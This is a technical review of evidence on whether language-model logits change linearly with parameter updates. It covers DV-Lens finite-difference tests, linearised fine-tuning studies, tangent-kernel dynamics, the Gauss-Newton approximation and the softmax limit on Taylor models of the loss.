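*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with finite differences over the whole vocabulary in 720 cases. The cases came from nine language models with up to 14 billion parameters and covered four depths and five types of weight matrix: the query, key, value and output attention matrices, and the feed-forward matrices.

The test slightly increases one of the activations fed into a linear layer and leaves the weights unchanged. The layer's output is a sum of the columns of its weight matrix, each multiplied by an activation, so at a single token position this has the same effect as rescaling the corresponding column, provided the activation isn't zero. The test is therefore close to a same-parameters comparison along a very simple direction.

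| Cases | Logits with the right sign of change | Overlap of the most affected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| Key matrices | 94.7% | 20.9% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 99.7% | 56.5% |
| Earliest layer sampled | 94.5% | 21.4% |
| Latest layer sampled | 99.96% | 67.2% |

The overlap column gives the fraction of the 32 tokens with the largest predicted rises and the 32 with the largest predicted falls that also appear in the matching lists of the 32 largest observed changes. Extending each observed list to 128 tokens raises the overall overlap to 61.3%, which means that many of the misses ranked between 33rd and 128th in the observed lists.

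Sign agreement may overstate how accurate the predictions are. If a change pushes almost every logit upwards, a prediction can get nearly all the signs right without capturing any change in the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. Cui and colleagues compare sign agreement with a 50% baseline, but a common shift in the logits would raise that baseline. Centring both sets of logits before comparing signs would remove this problem.

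The low overlap is also ambiguous. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the 32nd and 60th most affected tokens may have almost equal slopes, so a tiny error can swap them. DV-Lens readouts normally average the Jacobian over many prompts, which adds a mismatch unrelated to curvature. For the slope spread, the error in the largest and smallest slopes matters more than which tokens have them, and neither measure in the table gives that error.

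The improvement with depth is easier to interpret. A change in an early layer passes through more attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers before it reaches the logits, and each can make its effect less linear. All nine models were more linear at the latest sampled layer than at the earliest. Chang and colleagues used layer 10 of a 36-layer model, which is in the first third, so they probably did not test the layers where a linear approximation works best.

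### Fine-tuned models at their own parameters

Fine-tuning moves a model much further than one small step, but usually a short way compared with the size of its weights. Much of the evidence concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin trainable matrices. B normally starts at zero. After training, the added product is

ΔB(A + ΔA) = ΔB A + ΔB ΔA

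The linearised model includes only the first term on the right, so LoRA has a product error even if everything after the layer is linear.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, compared the linear approximation with the model's actual output at the same fine-tuned parameters. They fine-tuned with LoRA, with adapters (small trainable layers added to the network), and with QLoRA, a version of LoRA in which the frozen model uses 4-bit numbers. The trained parameters typically moved by 0.05% to 0.18% of the length of the whole pretrained model's parameter vector. The reported approximation error was below 1% of the model's output for full-precision models and below 3% for quantised ones.

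The detailed results are less uniform. These are the errors at a distance of 0.25%, the largest that Li and colleagues list:

| Model | LoRA | QLoRA | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.0054 | 0.0022 | 0.070 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.0052 | 0.0017 | 0.075 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.00014 | 0.00043 | 0.0069 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.0005 | 0.013 | 0.000003 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 0.023 | 0.0068 | 0.0000015 |

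Several entries exceed the limits in the text. The errors also do not fall steadily with model size, since the 13-billion-parameter model has the largest LoRA error and the smallest adapter error. The paper labels these figures "RSS", which normally stands for residual sum of squares. If they are squared relative errors, 0.0054 corresponds to an error of about 7%, not half a percent.

A bigger problem is that the error is measured relative to the whole output, including the starting output, which the linear approximation reproduces exactly. If fine-tuning changes an output from 10 to 10.5 and the linear prediction is 10.4, the error is about 1% of the output but 20% of the change. Only the error relative to the change measures how well the approximation predicts fine-tuning. The distance has a similar weakness, because it divides the movement of a small adapter by the norm of the entire model's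 weights. A change of 0.2% on that scale could be a large change to the adapter's own weights.

Li and colleagues also fitted linearised models to combinations of datasets, separately from real fine-tuning, and used them to forecast the fine-tuned accuracy. The linearised models used compressed gradients from the pretrained model. With enough gradient dimensions, the forecasts were within 5% of the true accuracy and needed about 105 times less computation. But the correlation between forecast and actual performance reached only 0.6, so the forecasts were much less reliable for ranking the combinations than for estimating their accuracy.

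*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses the same measure of error. It reports a same-parameters error of 1.0% of the output on CIFAR-10 images and 2.4% for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The second figure has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so the error was considerably larger for some models. The paper's results for large language models do not add evidence about parameter steps, because they come from expanding in the prompt embeddings.

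*ASCENT* (2026) used gradients to predict how small changes to low-rank components would affect a safety score, which measures behaviour rather than logits, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used 100 held-out harmful prompts and covered the method's own update, random directions and reversed steps. Predicted and actual changes agreed strongly, though less so at twice the step size. This is encouraging for larger models, but the score averages over many prompts and tokens, so errors in individual logits could cancel.

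### Fine-tuning against a separately trained linear model

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning more linear by keeping the parameters near their pretrained values. They added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from those values, and applied it only at steps where it would not work against reducing the training loss.

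Their theorems concern the separate-training gap under squared loss and very small steps. Let e be the length of the initial error vector over the training set. Let G bound the norm of the Jacobian, and let L bound the rate at which the Jacobian changes. With a constant penalty, the parameters stay within 2Ge/λ of their starting point, and after training for a time t the gap between the two models' outputs is at most

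2G²e (4Le/λ + 1) (t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ)

A stronger penalty shrinks the term containing the curvature L, but not the 1. The 1 arises because the proof applies the penalty to the network but not to the linearised model. With a very large λ, the network hardly moves while the linearised model keeps learning.

The bound also grows in proportion to t in a long run and soon stops being informative. Under the theorem's conditions, neither model's training error can rise, so each model stays within e of the targets and the two are never more than 2e apart. With a strong penalty, the bound exceeds 2e soon after t = 1/G². At that time the linearised model still has at least 14% of every component of its initial error, and usually far more of the slow components. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the two models agree at the end of training.

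The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser, whereas the theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive. The divergence in the table is the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

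| Task and penalty λ | Distance from start | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 0.106 | 74.6% |
| CoLA, 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 0.138 | 79.6% |
| CoLA, 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 0.200 | 80.4% |
| CoLA, 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 0.160 | 80.2% |
| CoLA, 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 0.210 | 79.7% |
| SST-2, 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| SST-2, 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
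| SST-2, 1 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| SST-2, 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| SST-2, 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

The method works best on CoLA with λ = 10, where the divergence is a third lower than without a penalty and accuracy is almost the same. Raising λ to 50 halves the divergence but lowers accuracy by five points. The trend is uneven. On CoLA, λ = 5 gives nearly as much divergence as no penalty at all, and on SST-2 the divergence peaks at λ = 0.1. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

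Even the lowest SST-2 divergence, 0.320, is large, about the same as the divergence from a prediction of 95% to one of 61%. Between λ = 50 and λ = 0 on SST-2, the distance grows 8.6 times but the output gap grows only 1.6 times, whereas a remainder with constant curvature would grow about 74 times. Either these runs had already left the range where a second-order estimate works, or the gap mostly reflects the different parameters the two models reached. Measuring the gap at the same parameters in these runs would have distinguished the two explanations.

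The table therefore doesn't fully support the title. The results show that a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to a linear model, sometimes with little loss in performance, but not that the linear model reproduces ordinary fine-tuning. The table also doesn't give the linearised model's own accuracy.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues provide a second kind of support by using the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning to predict how well it will go. They summarise the kernel by its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. Across four tasks, a higher condition number was associated with higher loss. The condition number was much less useful for predicting performance within a task. On the film-review dataset IMDb, three choices of which query and value matrices to train had condition numbers from 179 to 5,899, but accuracy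 stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), an earlier paper by Malladi and colleagues, gives a better idea of when fine-tuning is close to linear. They studied prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns classification into filling in a missing word. For example, a film review might end with "It was" and a blank, so the model can use what it already knows about words such as "great" and "terrible". They proved that training can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, including that the prompt is meaningful. When they compared kernel predictors with fine-tuned models, they found linear behaviour on some tasks but not others.

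This fits Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training. A good prompt starts the model close to the right answers, so the parameters don't have to move as far. A randomly initialised output layer would not start this close. The method alone, such as LoRA or fine-tuning, therefore doesn't determine whether training is nearly linear, because the same method can be nearly linear on a familiar task and far from linear on an unfamiliar one.

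### How the kernel changes during training

A third type of evidence comes from tracking the tangent kernel through training. Unlike the two comparisons, this involves no linear prediction of the outputs. If the kernel changes, the Jacobian has changed, and a single expansion cannot describe the whole run. But a stable kernel does not prove that the remainder is small, because the kernel JJᵀ on a fixed set of inputs can stay the same while J rotates.

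Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed several image classifiers through training. The kernel changed very quickly at first, and within three or four epochs (passes over the training data) it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of about three. It then changed at a slower, steady rate. Kernels taken from 15% to 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network.

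How well a linear model approximates the network therefore depends heavily on where the expansion starts. A model built after the first few epochs includes the features that the network learned during them, which a model built at random initialisation lacks. This is also a reason to expect fine-tuning to be more linear than training from scratch, since it starts from a network that has already been through the early phase.

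Later work on transformers shows a similar pattern. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten training points during an 800-epoch run of a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and plots of the kernel looked almost identical from epoch 219 on. Ten points is a small sample, and a falling learning rate would also make any kernel appear to settle.

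*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the kernel became more aligned with the training targets during training, including in a small BERT language model trained to classify sentences. The learning rate affected this alignment even when the product of learning rate and number of steps was the same. In an image classifier, 200 steps at a rate of 0.02 shifted the alignment further than 400 steps at 0.01. If the kernel were constant, the two runs would have ended in nearly the same place. This agrees with Haas and colleagues' argument that practical networks leave the linear regime because of large learning rates.

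*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a pretrained transformer's kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. Like the earlier results for random initialisation, the theorem concerns the limit of large width, and it does not establish that any existing language model is wide enough for a given task.

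Changes in a network's kernel during training can hurt generalisation. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, trained networks and their linearisations separately on many image tasks. The linearised networks were often much less accurate on ordinary image labels, but they could still rank some sets of tasks by their difficulty for the full networks. On other tasks, the linearised networks generalised better, which the researchers attributed mostly to kernel changes that made the full networks overfit. The size and sign of the difference depended on the architecture, the amount of data and the task, so a linearised network's accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the remainder.

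### Pretraining steps

There is the least evidence for pretraining, where language models do most of their learning. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the Taylor remainder bound to a different function, the map from the model's state at the start of a training window to its state at the end. It warns that this local bound does not justify extending the linear response to a disturbance that has grown over 200 steps.

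Its experiments support the caution. The researchers added a sensitivity score, measured at a single checkpoint, to a set of simple features to forecast how later training would diverge. The score reduced forecasting error by 6.3% for disagreement between the models' predicted tokens and by 4.0% for separation between their updates, but increased it for two other targets. None of the four differences was statistically significant in the paper's exact test. These results concern training trajectories, so they provide little evidence about how close to linear the logits are within one step.

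The same paper notes that the model's top token cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two. The same reasoning applies to the remainder. If the linearised logits put one token ahead of all others by 0.4, and no logit's remainder is larger than 0.2 in absolute value, the true logits cannot put another token ahead. If the predicted lead is only 0.02, remainders of 0.02 can change the top token. An average error over the vocabulary would not show this difference between confident and uncertain predictions.

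None of these works measures the remainder for every logit along a full optimiser step in the pretraining of a large model. Abreu and colleagues' Gauss-Newton training on linearised transformers comes closest, but it tests whether the linear model gives useful updates. Chang and colleagues' experiment would be easy to extend to this measurement. It would need to use the optimiser's actual update as the direction, move all layers at once, and track centred logits for the whole vocabulary. It would also need to report the error relative to the change in the logits, and the step size relative to each layer's weights.

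## From linear logits to a curved loss: the Gauss-Newton approximation

Abreu and colleagues' training method, like many other second-order optimisers, treats the logits as linear in the parameters when it calculates the curvature of the loss. This leaves out the curvature of the logits themselves, and in the three-class network that omission gives the loss curvature the wrong sign.

### The derivatives of the loss

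Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Along the step, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(τ) = log Σ_j exp(z_j(τ)) − Σ_k y_k z_k(τ)

Differentiating the logarithm gives Σ_j exp(z_j) z_j′ / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the average of the z_j′ weighted by the softmax probabilities. Hence

ℓ′ = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) z_k′

At τ = 0 this is the mean logit slope minus the correct class's slope, so the loss falls if the correct logit rises faster than the average.

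For the second derivative, both factors in each term can change:

ℓ″ = Σ_k p_k′ z_k′ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) z_k″

The rate of change of p_k is p_k(z_k′ − m), where m is the mean of the z_j′ under the current probabilities. Substituting this turns the first sum into Σ_k p_k z_k′² − m², which is a variance:

ℓ″ = Var_p(z′) + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) z_k″

Linear logits leave only the variance. Dropping the last sum when the logits do bend is the Gauss-Newton approximation.

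The same split applies to the whole Hessian of the loss. With J the Jacobian of the logits and H_k the Hessian of logit k, it is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) H_k

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and vᵀGv is the variance of the slopes along v. For a batch, both terms are averages over the examples. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* calls the dropped term the Nonlinear Modeling Error.

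Using G does not require forming it. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) describes how to multiply a matrix of this kind by a vector v. First, a Jacobian-vector product gives the slopes. For cross-entropy, the next step multiplies each slope's difference from the mean by p_k, and an ordinary backward pass then multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

### The wrong sign in the three-class network

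At the starting point, the network's probabilities are (0.682, 0.113, 0.205) and its slopes along d are (1, 0, 1.7). The mean slope is 1.031 and the variance is 0.212. The second derivatives of the logits are (0, 1, −2), as the polynomial path showed. If class 1 is correct, the dropped sum is

(0.682 − 1) × 0 + 0.113 × 1 + 0.205 × (−2) = −0.298

The true curvature is therefore 0.212 − 0.298 = −0.086. The loss curves downwards, and the Gauss-Newton approximation says that it curves upwards.

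A different label changes the dropped term but not the variance:

| Correct class | Gauss-Newton curvature | Dropped term | True curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 | −0.298 | −0.086 |
| 2 | 0.212 | −1.298 | −1.086 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 1.702 | 1.914 |

A shorter step does not fix this. The relative error of the linearised logits shrinks with τ, but the curvature and the part of it that Gauss-Newton drops both enter the loss multiplied by τ²/2, so their ratio stays the same. Logits can therefore be almost perfectly linear over a step while the Gauss-Newton matrix still gives the wrong curvature for the loss. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) notes that the classical Gauss-Newton approximation has no natural setting that controls its accuracy, as ε does for a finite difference.

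The example is also a counterexample to Martens's remark that, for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix wherever the Hessian exists. Neither hidden unit is at its kink, yet the dropped term is nonzero because weights in the two layers multiply. The remark does hold for second derivatives within a single layer. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* explains that, in the dropped term, these all contain the activation's second derivative, which is zero for a ReLU away from its kink.

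### When the dropped term is small

The dropped term is small if the logits are nearly linear along the step or if the predictions are nearly right. If every logit's second derivative along the step's direction is at most C in absolute value, then the dropped term is at most 2C(1 − p_y) in absolute value, because the values |p_k − y_k| sum to 2(1 − p_y). For squared error, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* proves the analogous bound, with the sum of the absolute residuals in place of 2(1 − p_y).

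This factor can become tiny for an image classifier that fits its training data, but not for a language model, because text is unpredictable. At a loss of 3.25, the target in one of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, the correct token typically has a probability of about 4%, and the factor is close to its maximum of 2.

The dropped term can still average out over examples. If we draw the label at random from the network's own probabilities, the three dropped terms in the table average to zero, since 0.682 × (−0.298) + 0.113 × (−1.298) + 0.205 × 1.702 ≈ 0. This holds for any network, because the average of p_k − y_k is then zero for every k. It is also why, for cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which uses labels drawn from the model. If a language model's probabilities matched the real frequencies of the next token, the dropped term would average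 out over a large enough batch, even though it is large for most individual tokens. Real models match those frequencies only approximately.

Published results differ on how much the term matters in practice. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work finding that the Gauss-Newton part closely tracks the overall Hessian during training. In *Error whitening*, McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) compared how a Gauss-Newton step and a Newton step, which uses the Hessian, change a small regression network's outputs. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.31 at a loss of about 0.01 and 0.90 at a loss of about 0.00001. These findings are compatible because the Gauss-Newton part often supplies the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, while second-order steps divide by the curvature and so are most sensitive to the small ones. McKay and colleagues also set the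 Hessian's negative eigenvalues to zero, which may explain some of the difference.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* studied image classifiers trained with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into each update. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% on ImageNet. GELU networks improved as the penalty strength rose to 0.1, while ReLU networks got worse over a similar range. Changing only the second derivatives that the software used, by giving ReLU an artificial one and removing GELU's, was enough to control whether the penalty helped. The term that Gauss-Newton drops therefore matters for this kind of training, although this doesn't show that an optimiser should include it.

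### Why an optimiser may prefer the positive version

A second-order optimiser approximates the loss by a quadratic and moves towards the quadratic's minimum. If g is the gradient of the loss and B is the curvature matrix, the minimum is at the step δ that solves Bδ = −g, provided that B is positive definite. Newton's method uses the Hessian for B, and the Gauss-Newton method uses G.

When class 1 is the correct class, the three-class network's loss has a slope of 0.031 along d, so it initially decreases along −d. The table compares the true loss in that direction with the two quadratic forecasts. No ReLU switches on or off over these distances.

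| Distance along −d | True loss | Forecast using the Hessian | Forecast using Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 0.15 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.381 |
| 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.309 | 0.458 |
| 1.5 | 1.192 | 0.240 | 0.575 |

The Hessian forecast is necessarily more accurate for small steps, but it falls without limit as the step grows. The Gauss-Newton forecast has a minimum at a step of 0.15, and stopping there lowers the loss. Newton's formula divides by the Hessian's negative curvature along this line, which reverses the step and sends it 0.36 along +d, to the quadratic's maximum. The true loss is lower there too, at 0.373, but mostly because a ReLU switches off on the way, and the Hessian contains no information about that. Without the switch, the loss would be 0.381.

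Martens gives a more general version of this argument. Negative curvature predicts that the loss will fall without limit, but the loss is bounded below, so the curvature must change further along the line. Positive curvature at worst underestimates how much the loss will rise. Martens also suggests that the network's curvature is less stable over distance than the loss's, because its sign depends on the activations and on the layers above. Every example contributes non-negative curvature to G, so contributions from different examples can't cancel, which should make G easier to estimate from a small batch. Martens presents these advantages as speculation, but several groups had found that G worked much better than the Hessian for training neural networks. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) points out that computing with either matrix is equally fast, so saving computation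 isn't the main reason to choose G.

A step can raise the loss even when the curvature is positive, because G can also be far too small. If class 3 is correct, the Gauss-Newton forecast has its minimum at τ = 3.15 along +d, where the true loss is 5.59, up from 1.58 at the start. Optimisers handle this by damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, or by a line search, which tries several fractions of the step and keeps the best. In this example, repeated halving has to shorten the step to an eighth of its length before the loss falls below its starting value.

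### Training language models with the full Gauss-Newton matrix

Most second-order optimisers for language models approximate the curvature further, usually by treating each layer separately. Abreu and colleagues wanted to know how much this hurts performance, so they tried to use the whole matrix. They trained LLaMA-style models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Each run began from a checkpoint that AdamW, a standard version of Adam, had trained on 5% of the usual amount of data.

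G is too large to invert, so each step solves an equivalent problem. It replaces the logits with their linearised version and the cross-entropy with its quadratic approximation, then trains this simplified model with an existing optimiser. For a trial change δ in the parameters, a Jacobian-vector product gives the change in the logits, Jδ. The gradient of the simplified loss is then

Jᵀ[(p − y) + (diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ]

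This is zero when Gδ = −g, so the minimum is the Gauss-Newton step. The inner optimiser was Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update roughly equal. A line search on the true loss then determined how much of the resulting change to apply, from a quarter to the full amount.

The main experiment counted the steps that a 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25 with very large batches:

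| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 |
| SOAP | 292 |

SOAP, the best of the existing optimisers tested, runs Adam in rotated coordinates based on approximate curvature. The layerwise method linearises the model in one layer's parameters at a time, solves for each layer separately, and combines the changes. Its result suggests that most of the benefit does not depend on curvature between layers.

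A step means something different for each method. Gauss-Newton and SOAP both used batches of 240 million tokens. SOAP made one update per batch, while Gauss-Newton split each batch into pieces of about 131,000 tokens and made a Muon update on each piece, so each of its 54 steps contained about 1,800 updates to the simplified model. The whole run used around 13 billion tokens, although about 3 billion is usual for a model of this size. With 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton performed about as well as SOAP for batches of up to 4 million tokens and did better only with larger ones. At 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW finished above 4.4.

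The method also needs a lot of compute. Abreu and colleagues describe it as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the computing resources they list imply a much larger gap. Their 150-million-parameter runs took 6 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU with ordinary optimisers, and one to three days on four with Gauss-Newton. That is about 15 times as much GPU time at either end of these ranges. The 1.5 figure may describe a more efficient implementation in the paper, which adds only one forward pass to each ordinary training step.

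### Keeping the full loss

Abreu and colleagues also tried linearising the logits without simplifying the cross-entropy. Optimisation researchers have long studied this idea as the prox-linear method. In the version that *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps* (2016) analyses, each step linearises the inner function, leaves the convex outer function unchanged, and adds a penalty on the distance moved. *Deep Frank-Wolfe For Neural Network Optimization* (2018) applied a similar "loss-preserving linearization" to neural networks.

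Keeping the full loss made little difference to the final result, but only Gauss-Newton needed the line search for stable training. This is probably because the quadratic fixes the curvature at the starting probabilities, which badly underestimates how much the loss rises when a step spoils a confident prediction. For example, suppose the correct one of two options has a probability of 0.99 and a step reduces its logit lead by 10. The quadratic gives a loss of 0.61, but the true cross-entropy is 5.41, even if the logits are perfectly linear. The line search may therefore have compensated mostly for the simplified loss, so the need for it is not good evidence that the logits changed nonlinearly.

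But the full loss does not always limit the step. In the three-class network with class 3 correct, the cross-entropy of the linearised logits keeps falling however far the step goes along d, because the third logit has the largest slope. The classical method limits the step with a distance penalty. Abreu and colleagues' basic version has no such penalty, so the limited number of inner updates and conflicts with other examples in the batch probably kept the step bounded instead.

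### What good updates say about linearity

The experiments show that a linear model of the logits can produce very good update directions for a language model. Abreu and colleagues measured the loss and not the remainder, so it remains unclear whether the logits followed the linear prediction over the step.

A line search can succeed, and its direction can be excellent, even if the linearised logits are wrong by the end of the full step. If the loss initially falls along a direction, moving some distance that way will reduce it, and the search uses the true model to look for that distance. The inner training also started from the parameters at the end of the previous full step, before the line search shortened it, so the linear model had to be used at points the real model never reached.

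The comparison with the full-loss version also doesn't test the linearisation of the logits, because both versions use linear logits. Abreu and colleagues conclude that higher-order terms of the loss may not be critical for speed, but this covers only the terms of cross-entropy beyond second order. A more relevant comparison is with Muon training the real model on the same small batches, which the paper treats as the limit of what its method could achieve. That run uses the true slopes at every update, while Gauss-Newton keeps one expansion for hundreds or thousands of updates. A gap between them would still combine the effects of the logits' curvature, the quadratic loss and the line search.

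The layerwise method needed smaller steps, and its line search went down to about 4% of the full change. This could happen even if the logits were linear, with no products between layers. If each of 12 layers independently makes the whole correction, their combined effect is up to 12 times too large.

Perfectly linear outputs also do not guarantee that a Gauss-Newton optimiser will do well. In *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) construct a linear regression problem in which the Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly the Hessian. Keeping only the diagonal of that matrix, as optimisers often do to save computation, hides the strong correlations between some of the inputs. The method then reduces to plain gradient descent, and a scaling like Adam's converges faster when it uses the full gradient. They also give a logistic example in which Adam's scaling does better even when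 the optimiser uses the matrix's true eigenvectors. This doesn't contradict Abreu and colleagues, because the logistic result assumes a learning rate that never increases, whereas a line search can lengthen or shorten every step.

### Can Gauss-Newton beat Newton?

McKay and colleagues argue that Gauss-Newton has an advantage over Newton's method beyond requiring less computation. In gradient descent with very small steps, the tangent kernel JJᵀ makes some errors shrink much faster than others. A Gauss-Newton step cancels the kernel if the Jacobian has full row rank, apart from the directions that the softmax ignores. In that ideal case, every error p − y decays at the same exponential rate, which McKay and colleagues call error whitening. Newton's method lacks this property because it keeps the term that Gauss-Newton drops, and that term depends on how the network represents its function.

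The paper's explanation uses the Jacobian at each moment, so it needs the logits to be linear only over one small step at a time. In the three-class network, the dropped term is larger than the Gauss-Newton curvature for a step of any size. This weakens the part of the paper's motivation which claims that the term vanishes in a small enough neighbourhood because the network is nearly linear there.

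The experiments used a line search and approximate versions of all the matrices. McKay and colleagues also tested JᵀJ, which leaves out the curvature of the loss. In the regression task, the networks learned a wavy function of two inputs by minimising the fourth power of the error. In the classification task, they learned to recognise handwritten digits by minimising cross-entropy.

| Optimiser | Regression, mean squared error | Digits, accuracy |
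|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 84.9% |
| JᵀJ only | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 98.1% |
| Newton | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% |
| Muon | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.4% |
| Adam | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.7% |

Gauss-Newton performed by far the best on regression but the worst on digit classification, behind Newton. The paper's cross-entropy results therefore contradict its subtitle, "Why Gauss-Newton outperforms Newton", unless "Gauss-Newton" also includes the method that uses JᵀJ. Standard Gauss-Newton reached about 90% accuracy on the digits within roughly ten steps and then got worse. McKay and colleagues attribute this to the softmax matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose eigenvalues approach zero as predictions become confident, which makes inverting the matrix unstable.

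Confident mistakes make the problem worse. With two options, the ideal Gauss-Newton step raises the correct option's logit lead by 1/p_y, where p_y is that option's probability. If p_y is 0.01, the lead rises by 100, and a linear prediction is hard to trust over so large a change. Abreu and colleagues used enormous batches and stopped their inner optimiser after a limited number of updates, which probably both protected them from such steps. The digit experiment, by contrast, used batches of 512 images and inverted its approximate matrix directly.

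### Linearising the margin

The Gauss-Newton matrix depends on which part of the calculation we treat as linear. Martens passes on Schraudolph's advice to leave as much as possible in the loss, as long as the loss stays convex, because the approximation keeps all of the loss's curvature. Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, move in the opposite direction to save computation. They combine all the wrong classes into one score and subtract the correct logit:

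s = log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) − z_y

The cross-entropy is exactly log(1 + exp(s)), so the loss and its gradient do not change. Treating s as linear, instead of the separate logits, gives the curvature

p_y(1 − p_y)(s′)²

where s′ is the average slope of the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, minus the slope of the correct class. Compared with ordinary Gauss-Newton, this omits the variance of the slopes among the wrong classes, multiplied by 1 − p_y. It omits nothing when there are only two classes, and little when one wrong class is much more probable than the rest.

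In the three-class network with class 1 correct, the loss is large. The two wrong classes have slopes of 0 and 1.7, which average 1.098, so s′ is only 0.098. The retained curvature is 0.002 and the omitted curvature is 0.210. Without damping, a step along this line would be about 100 times longer than the ordinary Gauss-Newton step.

Korbit and Zanon used strong damping, and in their tests the omission did little harm. One experiment trained only the output layer of an image classifier with 196 classes, so the logits were exactly linear in the trained parameters and the ordinary Gauss-Newton matrix equalled the Hessian. The fast version reached 44.4% accuracy and the full version 44.3%. The fast version took 3.5 seconds to reach 44%, compared with 4.4 seconds for the full version. By the end, the omitted part made up 41% of the total curvature, measured by the sum of the eigenvalues.

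The saving grows with the number of classes. In a synthetic test with 4,096 classes, each update was 2.85 times faster. When training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), steps were 1.25 times faster, and accuracy was 67.1% against 66.8% for the full matrix. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum was faster than both and reached 68.2%. Korbit and Zanon did not train a language model. Its much larger vocabulary should increase the saving, but the omitted variance tends to be large when many wrong tokens are plausible at once, as they can be in language modelling.

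## The softmax limit on Taylor models of the loss

A second-order optimiser replaces the loss along a step with a quadratic. With a softmax, adding cubic and higher terms improves this approximation only up to a certain step length. Beyond that length, extra terms eventually make it worse, even if the logits are exactly linear. Sao showed that this length is at least π/Δ_a, where Δ_a is the slope spread, and proposed π/Δ_a as a cap on training steps.

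### Why a smooth loss has a limited Taylor series

With linear logits, the softmax divides by the sum

F(τ) = Σ_k w_k exp(a_k τ), where w_k = exp(z_k(0))

and the loss is −z_y(0) − a_y τ + log F(τ). Every term of F is positive when τ is real, so F is never zero and the loss is smooth at every real step length.

Whether a Taylor series converges also depends on the function's behaviour at complex τ. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but its series around x = 0, 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, diverges beyond x = 1 because the function is infinite at x = i, which is also at distance 1 from x = 0. The exponentials in F can likewise sum to zero at complex τ, where log F has a singularity. The convergence radius of the loss is the distance from τ = 0 to the nearest zero of F.

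Physicists call F a partition function, and Lee and Yang used the complex zeros of partition functions to study phase transitions. *Lee-Yang zeros and large-deviation statistics of a molecular zipper* (2017) explains that these zeros are logarithmic singularities of the free energy and come in complex-conjugate pairs. Sao calls the zeros of F "ghosts of softmax".

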